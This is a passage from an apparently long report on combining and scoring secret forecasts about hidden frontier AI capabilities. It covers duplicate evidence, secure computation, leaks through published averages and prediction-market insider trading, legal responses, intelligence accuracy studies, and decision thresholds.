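|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | **87%** | **43%** |
| Average of probabilities or log-odds | 43% | 43% |
| Extremizing from 50%, *a* = 2 | 36% | 36% |
| Extremizing from the prior, *a* = 2 | 69% | 69% |
| Surprisingly popular | "Yes" | No answer |
| Pivoting | 63% | 43% |

Only the last two methods give different results depending on whether evidence is separate or shared, and neither requires anyone to reveal a report. Pivoting still falls well short of 87%, and it can give impossible results, such as 110% when the average forecast is 80% and the average guess is 50%.

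A combiner who can't ask these questions can still use how closely the forecasts agree to judge whether the analysts share evidence. Three separate sources would all raise alarms only about 5% of the time, while a single shared source would raise one 28% of the time. If the combiner starts out thinking that shared and separate evidence are equally likely, three alarms should raise the probability of shared evidence to 85%. The best forecast is then 0.85 × 43% + 0.15 × 87%, or about 50%. Agreement among analysts should therefore count for less when nobody knows where their evidence came from than when their sources are known to be separate.

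### What happens when groups discuss their evidence

Letting analysts talk to each other may not be enough to pool their evidence, because groups often fail to use facts that only one member knows. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member received all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. When each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups did. Together, the members of these groups still had all the facts, but they mostly discussed what they all knew already.

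The students might have disagreed about what makes a good president. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed this problem in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a numerical rating and paying people to choose the best candidate. Groups with divided information still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, a fact that everyone in a group knows is more likely to come up than a fact only one person knows, partly because more people can mention it. If each of three people remembers and mentions any given fact they know half the time, a fact all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one person has a 50% chance.

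A meta-analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people, found that groups spend most of their time discussing information that members already share (summarized in Jarrett 2009). Groups did better when a question had a correct answer than when they were looking for a consensus. Structured discussion helped people share information, but groups whose members knew different things shared less, even though they had more to gain. A separate analysis of 45 results found that the bias toward shared information was smaller than expected, particularly when groups had few options and less than half an hour to talk.

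This could badly mislead officials discussing Northfield. Suppose all three analysts know the same two reassuring facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and each analyst also has a separate alarming report with a ratio of 3. Each analyst's own evidence gives odds of 0.25 × ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.19, or 16%. Their combined evidence gives odds of 0.25 × ½ × ½ × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1.69, or 63%. A meeting that dwells on the two reassuring facts would leave everyone near 16% and more confident.

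*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) argues that a group needs to discuss a lot of information without favoring some of it over the rest. A chair could have each person list what they think only they know, then have the group discuss those lists first. People in different compartments usually can't share such lists. Delphi lets them exchange estimates, but it doesn't reveal whether their evidence overlaps.

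### Passing on a judgment without the facts

The most direct solution is for each person to report a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, along with a code for its original source. The combiner can then count each source once. Suppose one analyst reports "K7, ratio 3", a second "K7, ratio 3; M2, ratio 2", and a third "R4, ratio 3". If the prior odds are 0.25, counting K7 once gives odds of 0.25 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 4.5, or a probability of 82%. Without the codes, the combiner would count K7 twice and get 93%.

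If analysts give different ratios for the same source, the combiner can average the logarithms of those ratios. Source codes don't show when two informants heard the same rumor, because each informant has a separate code. The combiner can infer from the codes which agencies share a source, and from a ratio of 100 that someone has nearly decisive evidence. The combiner should therefore be someone who is allowed to know those things, even if they can't read the reports.

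Agencies can also write a summary at a lower classification. Intelligence officers call this a tearline, because the shareable part used to appear below a line where someone could tear the page. A tearline might read, "Reliable evidence moderately supports the claim that Northfield has such a model." The word "moderately" can cause large errors when several people use it. Three separate summaries give a probability of 67% if the combiner takes the word to mean a ratio of 2, but 97% if the combiner takes it to mean 5. Agencies could avoid much of this error by publishing the ratio that each word stands for. Each summary should also carry a code identifying its source, since three agencies may have summarized the same report.

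Some evidence makes sense only when one person sees all of it. Suppose one officer knows that two secret projects took the cyber test, and that Alder passed and Birch failed, but doesn't know which project is Northfield's. Another knows that Northfield's project is Alder but hasn't seen the results. Each might reasonably give a 50% chance that Northfield's project passed, and report a likelihood ratio of 1. If they shared what they know, they could conclude that it passed. Satopää and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the correct combined forecast changes while both individual forecasts stay the same. No method that passes on only numbers can solve this problem.

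A trusted person with access to every compartment can avoid counting shared evidence twice by reading the files, removing duplicates and reporting one probability. But that person's mistakes then affect the whole forecast, and a spy would learn more from them than from anyone else. A second reader could make an independent estimate from the same files. An agency could also have an AI model read the files on an isolated computer, then erase the model's working memory. Fewer people would then know all the secrets, but the agency would still have to guard the files and check the model's reasoning.

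Secure computation is a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a result without revealing what each person contributed. The three analysts can use a simple version to add up their evidence. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so each analyst writes it in hundredths, as 110. Each then splits 110 into three numbers, choosing the first two at random and the third so that the sum ends in 110. Each keeps one number and sends one to each colleague.

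| | Held by analyst 1 | Held by analyst 2 | Held by analyst 3 | Last three digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1's numbers | 412 | 975 | 723 | 110 |
| Analyst 2's numbers | 238 | 604 | 268 | 110 |
| Analyst 3's numbers | 851 | 77 | 182 | 110 |
| **Last three digits of the sum** | **501** | **656** | **173** | **330** |

Each analyst announces only the total of the numbers they hold. The three totals give 330, which represents 3.30, the natural logarithm of about 27. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 27 gives odds of about 6.8, or a probability of 87%. No analyst has seen a colleague's original 110, only numbers that look random.

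This protection is limited, because any two analysts who cooperate can subtract their own contributions from the total and learn the third's. With only two participants, each learns the other's contribution. The calculation also still gives 87% if all three read the same report, and it can't detect someone who lies. More elaborate methods can privately compare source codes first, so that duplicates count once. Solving the Alder and Birch problem would require the officers to put the facts themselves into the calculation, in a form that a computer can match. A trusted combiner will be simpler for most agencies.

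### What a published forecast can reveal

A published average can reveal individual forecasts that were meant to stay secret. Suppose an agency publishes the average forecast of a five-person pool each week, and it rises from 20% to 35%. If only one member could have received new evidence, an outsider can multiply the 15-point rise by five and infer that this person's forecast rose by 75 points, perhaps from 20% to 95%. In a pool of 100, the same change would have moved the average by only 0.75 points, which would be hidden by ordinary changes of opinion.

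An outsider who doesn't know the members can still learn a lot from the jump. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that the agency has just received strong evidence. If it has, a jump this large would follow 60% of the time. In other weeks, one would happen 2% of the time. After seeing the jump, the outsider should raise the probability from 5% to 61%, which is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.019).

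Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reports that Kalshi, a US prediction market, looked into a handful of small bets on the person who then got the job. Few people would normally know about such an appointment in advance, so even small bets can look informative, but these could also have been lucky guesses.

An agency can delay publication, round the numbers or refuse to publish until enough people have answered. It can also add random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, which is often acceptable. But if the forecast hasn't changed and the agency publishes it nine times with fresh noise, an outsider can average the results and reduce the noise to about 3 points. For a small cleared pool, it is usually better to withhold the forecast until the secret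 no longer matters.

### Insiders on public prediction markets

Public markets can also leak secrets, because people who know a secret can make money by betting on it. The best-known case involves the US capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier who helped plan the operation, bet about $33,034 on related questions at the prediction market Polymarket. Prosecutors say he made a profit of about $409,881.

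Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). His trial was due to open on December 7, according to Cohen's *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster* (2026).

If the allegation is true, the soldier paid about 7 cents for each dollar received, so market prices were still low while someone with direct knowledge was buying. Anyone who looked only at the price would have thought the operation unlikely, though noticing a new account repeatedly betting on it might have made them suspicious.

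AI companies have had similar problems. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. The data firm Unusual Whales also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video tool Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

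In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and four of the accounts made over $13,000. These patterns suggest insider trading, but they don't show who placed the bets.

In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo used confidential company data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on the most searched-for people of 2025 (Fortune, 2026), but BeInCrypto reports that the same account had earlier won over $150,000 by predicting the release date of one of Google's Gemini models. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss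 the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

Nobody knows how common insider trading is. *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a study by the nonprofit Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which identified 152 accounts that made $8 million on military and defense questions and won 97.2% of their bets on average. The group looked for accounts that had won unlikely bets, which partly explains the high success rate. Its method also missed Van Dyke's account.

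*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, an earlier report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found that bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less won 25% of the time on political questions and 14% of the time across the whole site. Insider trading could explain the difference, but so could higher average prices for the political bets, since long shots with higher prices should win more often.

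Other traders have learned to watch for these bets. According to Chepkova, one suspicious account bet on US military action in Iran hours before the strikes of June 2025, and a bot and a large trader followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. A foreign intelligence service could watch for the same kind of bets, or place them itself to mislead others.

A forecaster who uses these trades as evidence has to avoid the mistake in the three-analyst example. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of coming out this week, and a large bet from a new account is ten times as likely if the release is coming as if it isn't. Seeing that bet should raise the forecaster's estimate to 53%. If two copycats then place the same bet and the forecaster counts all three bets as separate evidence, the estimate rises to 99%.

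### Legal and company responses

The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that to convict someone of trading on secret information, US prosecutors generally have to show that the trader breached a duty, such as a promise of confidentiality to an employer. An OpenAI engineer who bet on an unannounced model would probably have breached such a duty, but an outsider who worked out the same fact from satellite photographs probably would not have.

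The main federal rule is less certain to cover these bets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has a rule against fraud involving "swaps" and some other contracts. It considers many prediction-market contracts to be swaps, but courts have disagreed about sports contracts. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) notes that Van Dyke's case was the first in which the CFTC filed insider-trading charges over prediction-market contracts. The judge left for trial the question of whether Van Dyke's contracts were swaps, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026).

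Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud law, but two appeals court decisions limit it. One held that information about a federal agency's coming decisions isn't "property" under that law, so the law might be hard to use against someone who bet on a secret decision to designate a covered frontier model. A separate law bars federal employees from using such information to trade swaps, so a case over such a bet could also depend on whether it counts as a swap. The other decision requires a company's secret to have commercial value, which an AI release date usually would.

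In February 2026, the CFTC warned traders that it would pursue misuse of confidential information. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) notes that the warning also covers people who can influence the outcome. This matters for AI because an employee who bets that a model will miss a safety threshold may be able to affect how testers run the test. The CFTC has since proposed a rule on prediction-market contracts, according to Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026).

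Some bills in Congress would go further. The BETS OFF Act, for example, would stop CFTC-registered markets from listing certain noncommercial questions if anyone knows the answers in advance. That could rule out many questions about what a company's hidden models can already do. Excluding them would reduce the incentive to leak, but forecasters would lose a possible source of evidence.

Prediction markets once welcomed insiders. Gizmodo quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market." Kalshi now bans trading by anyone with access to the relevant secret, even if they have no duty to keep it. Chepkova reports that Kalshi also plans to collect employment information from people who want to trade on sensitive questions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants all markets to verify traders' identities and withhold suspicious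 winnings, and would ban the questions most open to abuse.

AI companies mainly rely on staff rules to prevent insiders from betting on confidential information. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Google put Spagnuolo on leave and called betting on confidential information a severe breach of its policy, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Google Employee Charged in Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (2026). Companies and agencies that run secret forecasts should extend such rules to everyone cleared to take part, including outside evaluators. A ban on betting about any AI developer would be easier to enforce than a ban on using secret information, because nobody would have to prove what the person knew when they placed the bet.

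## Scoring the forecasts and putting them to use

An agency can collect and combine forecasts carefully without knowing whether they are accurate. Most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). When researchers scored the forecasts of one Canadian intelligence office, they found them very accurate. The US intelligence community's prediction market also did well in a disputed comparison with written reports, but hardly anyone used its forecasts.

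### Keeping a secret record

The record can be a simple table on a closed network. For each forecast, the forecaster enters the question, the date, the probability, the main reasons and the evidence level. The evidence level shows whether the forecast relies on public information, a company's confidential information or a particular compartment. Nobody may edit an entry later, so a forecaster who changes their mind adds a new one.

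Someone who made none of the forecasts settles each question on a fixed date. If the answer is still hidden, the question stays on the list with a new date, because the questions nobody can settle may be the ones about the best-hidden models. The agency should also choose in advance which forecasts to score, such as those in effect 90 and 30 days before the deadline.

A Brier score means little by itself, since it depends on how hard the questions were. The agency can compare it with a simple baseline, such as the rate at which similar events happened in earlier years. Suppose that rate was 30%, and 18 of this year's 60 events happen. Forecasting 30% for every event scores 0.21. If the open crowd scores 0.17 on the same questions and the cleared pool scores 0.13, the crowd's error is 19% below the baseline and the pool's is 38% below. The 0.04 gap reflects both the secret evidence and any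 difference in skill. When the agency can't publish a question, a few cleared people who have read only the public file can stand in for the crowd.

### How little ten rare events can prove

Suppose there are ten questions, each about a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 5% each time, a complacent one says 1%, and an alarmed one says 20%. The table gives their Brier scores, assuming the events are independent.

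| Events that happen | Chance of this | Says 1% | Says 5% | Says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| One | 32% | 0.0981 | 0.0925 | 0.1000 |
| Two | 7% | 0.1961 | 0.1825 | 0.1600 |

The complacent forecaster gets the best score 60% of the time, despite understating the risk fivefold. Ten questions without a disaster are only 1.5 times as likely if the true chance per question is 1% rather than 5%. The agency would need about 930 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the 5% forecasts are better.

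No agency will have 930 questions about AI disasters. Agencies can learn more from questions about frequent events, such as whether a model will break into at least 5, 10 or 15 of 20 test targets. But three questions about one model provide less evidence than one question about each of three models, because a surprisingly good model will change all three answers about it at once.

### The Canadian forecasts

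The best evidence that an agency can score its own forecasts comes from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior Canadian officials. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 of its analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had put a probability beside each forecast in internal versions of their reports but left the numbers out of the finished ones. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later worked out what had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

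The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't. Here, discrimination removed 76% of the uncertainty, and miscalibration added only a little to the score.

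The limited miscalibration came mostly from underconfidence, with analysts giving probabilities too close to 50%, especially on the harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the usual extremizing formula, multiplying the log-odds by 2.2, which cut the typical gap from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which changed 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, worked almost as well. It also changed 90% to 100%, and no agency should copy that step, because a formula is not enough reason to tell a minister that something is certain.

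Analysts may be underconfident out of caution, because they have to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that forecasts could become even vaguer because agencies train analysts to avoid overconfidence and virtually ignore underconfidence. But the Canadian correction would have made forecasts worse in the US intelligence market, where traders already expected too many events to happen. It would have raised a 70% forecast to 87%. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before correcting any forecasts.

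The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, and some of their forecasts look easy. One was that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes tested whether easy topics explained most of the analysts' skill, using 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. These forecasts were also accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the easy-topic explanation. For example, forecasts that the reports presented as key judgments were as good as the rest.

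A fifth of the numerical forecasts in the first study had outcomes too ambiguous to score, usually because the forecasts were worded imprecisely. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090. More importantly, no open crowd answered the same questions, so the study can't show how much the analysts' secret information helped.

US reports can be scored too, even when they express likelihood in words instead of numbers. MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, tested a scoring method on ten open-source intelligence products, including the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. Events forecast in stronger language happened more often.

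### Probability words and numbers

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners gave it about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouraging. US analysts must now choose their words for probability from an official list in *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

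| Official terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The standards separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may think an event is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. The standards forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers could confuse them.

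These words are too coarse for some decisions about AI. An official who would act at 10% can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 6% or 19%. The scale also has no term for anything below 1%. An analyst limited to the official words would probably write "remote" for both yearly epidemic risks in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 0.3% and 1.5%, although the second is five times the first.

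Mandel and Irwin found that the Canadian forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. Printing the number beside each word would avoid this and take very little effort.

Some practitioners disagree. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the official scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call to the person who needs it. That is a fair objection to requiring a number in every conversation, but a much weaker one to requiring a number in a written forecast that could lead an agency to shut down a network or delay a model's release.

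Numerical probabilities have failed to catch on in US intelligence before. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency began adding percentages to two of its main product lines in January 1976. Nearly four decades later, US agencies were still looking for better ways to express uncertainty.

### Why officials ignored the US market

For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about the failure to use forecasts from the intelligence market and prediction polls. One estimated that the market's forecasts appeared in 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in ten years. None of the 25 knew of any attempt to put poll forecasts into a finished report.

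Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics. Analysts had little to gain professionally from using the market, and managers may have feared a record of their mistakes. The market also gave a junior analyst's opinion the same standing as a senior one's. No office had the job of getting the market's forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mission, and funding expired in 2020.

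Lack of interest came up in 56% of the interviews. One person argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another thought the questions were skewed toward things that were easy to measure. In 48% of the interviews, people said that analysts and officials doubted the forecasts' accuracy or didn't know about it. One former skeptic had assumed the traders were "people who were bored" and had no actual job. Difficulty using the platform and distrust of its methods each came up in only 8% of the interviews.

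The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample was small and the researchers recruited participants mainly through earlier forecasting projects and personal contacts. Participants could also give more than one reason. Still, the pattern suggests that better software would have made little difference.

Many of those interviewed thought a senior official had to demand the forecasts. One suggested putting some in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, because other offices would then want the same attention. Sixty percent supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, but others expected analysts to treat such a requirement as a formality. An agency could start by requiring this only for forecasts linked to a specific decision. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests that the officials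 who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

The closest thing to a US successor was INFER, later renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has also closed. The National Intelligence Council backed it from 2021, and it launched under the new name in September 2024 (RAND, 2024). One of its researchers was still presenting its work in December 2025, in a class listed as OECD's *Crowdsourced Forecasting in Support of Government Foresight* (2025). By the time it closed, it had collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people.

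There is no public sign of a classified replacement, though the agencies might not announce one. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend building forecasting into techniques that analysts already use, such as red teams and scenario planning. This might meet less resistance than a separate platform, but someone would still need to be assigned to collect and score the forecasts.

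### Turning a probability into an action

Suppose an attacker may soon have a model above the cyber threshold, and officials must decide whether to speed up repairs to government networks. The expected costs in this example are invented, and they depend on whether the model exists.

| Decision | The model exists | It doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up repairs now | $130 million | $40 million |
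| Wait | $250 million | $0 |

Acting too early wastes $40 million if there is no model. Acting too late costs an extra $120 million if there is one. Officials should act when the probability is above

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + extra cost of acting late)

or 40 ÷ (40 + 120) = 25%. At a probability of 20%, acting costs an average of $58 million and waiting costs $50 million. At 40%, acting costs $76 million and waiting costs $100 million. The difference between 20% and 40%, which one of the officials interviewed thought seldom mattered, changes the decision here.

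Cheaper steps have lower thresholds. If listing the most vulnerable systems costs $2 million and would save $40 million if the model exists, it is worth doing at any probability above 5%. Paying for more evidence can also be worthwhile. At a probability of 25%, both choices cost an average of $62.5 million. If a quick, reliable test could show whether the model exists, officials would pay for repairs only if it did, and the average cost would fall to 0.25 × $130 million = $32.5 million. The test would be worth up to the difference, $30 million.

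The rule works only if the forecasts are reasonably calibrated. An official using a 25% threshold with the uncorrected Canadian forecasts would have acted on events forecast at 25%, which the correction suggests happened closer to 10% of the time. Officials should also write down the threshold before they see the forecast, so that someone who dislikes the forecast can't move the threshold.

Acting successfully on a good forecast can make it look wrong. If officials repair the networks and no attack follows, a forecast of an attack will count as a false alarm. The agency should therefore keep separate scores for the forecast that the model exists and for any forecast of harm.

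### Preparing without predictions

Governments could instead build abilities that would help in many kinds of crisis. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue for this because experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive, and plans for one predicted crisis may not fit the next. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Thresholds can also delay action while people argue about whether a model has crossed one.

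Their method starts with four kinds of threat: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and a dangerous concentration of power. For each, planners write eight scenarios that differ in specified ways, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rate which government abilities would help in each scenario and whether officials could use them in time. In a pilot, the abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, so they treat the ranking as an illustration.

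This is a strong case for preparing without waiting for a precise forecast, but governments still need forecasts because they can't afford every ability on the list. Perry World House points out that every policy decision involves a forecast of its effects. Weighting all the scenarios equally is also a judgment about how much each one matters.

Suppose one emergency team would help in 12 of the 24 scenarios that aren't about cyberattacks, and another would help only in the eight cyber scenarios. If all 32 scenarios are equally likely, the first team has a 37.5% chance of being useful in the next crisis and the second has a 25% chance. If forecasters think there is a 60% chance that the next crisis will be a cyberattack, the first team's chance falls to 20% and the second's rises to 60%. Mengesha and colleagues accept that planners can add weights like these, but warn that predictions bring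 biases.

They also favor "if-then commitments", in which a company or government agrees in advance what to do once a model crosses a threshold, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. But when the model is undisclosed, officials may have only a probability that it has already crossed the threshold, and they still need a rule for acting on that probability.

A sensible government would start building widely useful abilities now, since many take years to develop. It would use forecasts to decide when to take expensive or disruptive measures and which specialized abilities to add.

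### Who can check a secret forecast

An inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee could check the record without publishing it. Cleared staff could pick 30 entries at random and compare them with dated backups and the evidence used to settle the questions. If someone had improperly changed 10% of the entries in a large record, a thorough check of 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one changed entry.

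US oversight focuses mainly on how analysts write and reason. Since 2004, the law has required evaluations of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University. ODNI's standards require regular reviews of reports and require officials to prepare the findings for Congress. The standards include accuracy but don't require agencies to score forecasts against what happened. ODNI also has an analytic ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. The ombuds operates independently but reports to the same deputy director who runs the reviews. Congress could strengthen the system by requiring an annual accuracy score.

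Forecasts about covered frontier models are harder to check, because someone must also check the NSA's classified benchmark and how the NSA director applies it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a developer can't see or contest the benchmark.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having government-funded research centers assess the benchmark. Candidates include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services. The reviews would take extra time and money.

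The centers could catch technical errors, such as testing a model on problems from its training data. Since the Pentagon funds them, letting them report directly to the intelligence committees would make them more independent. The assessors could also rerun the benchmark on older models whose abilities are well known, and report whether the threshold has changed since the last review.

### What agencies could publish

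Canada has shown that an intelligence service can release a lot of information about its accuracy. The Canadian government made public a report by Mandel, Barnes and Richards, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, which covered 1,422 forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), a dataset with the same title as the 2014 study, gives each forecast's probability, outcome, difficulty, importance and Brier score. Its listed contents don't include the wording of the forecasts.

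An agency forecasting hidden AI models has fewer questions and should release less. Once a year, it could publish its average Brier score, the baseline's score, the number of unsettled questions and a calibration table like this invented one.

| Forecast range | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20% | 70 | 10% | 4 (6%) |
| 20–55% | 35 | 36% | 10 (29%) |
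| 55–80% | 25 | 68% | 20 (80%) |
| 80–99% | 20 | 90% | 19 (95%) |

Outsiders could see that the forecasts were useful and perhaps a little underconfident, without learning which companies they concerned. The agency should merge any row with only a few forecasts. It should also merge any row in which every event happened, because anyone who learned that a question was in that row would know its answer. Each year's table should cover only questions settled that year. With a running total, a reader could subtract the old version from the new one and isolate the latest few answers.
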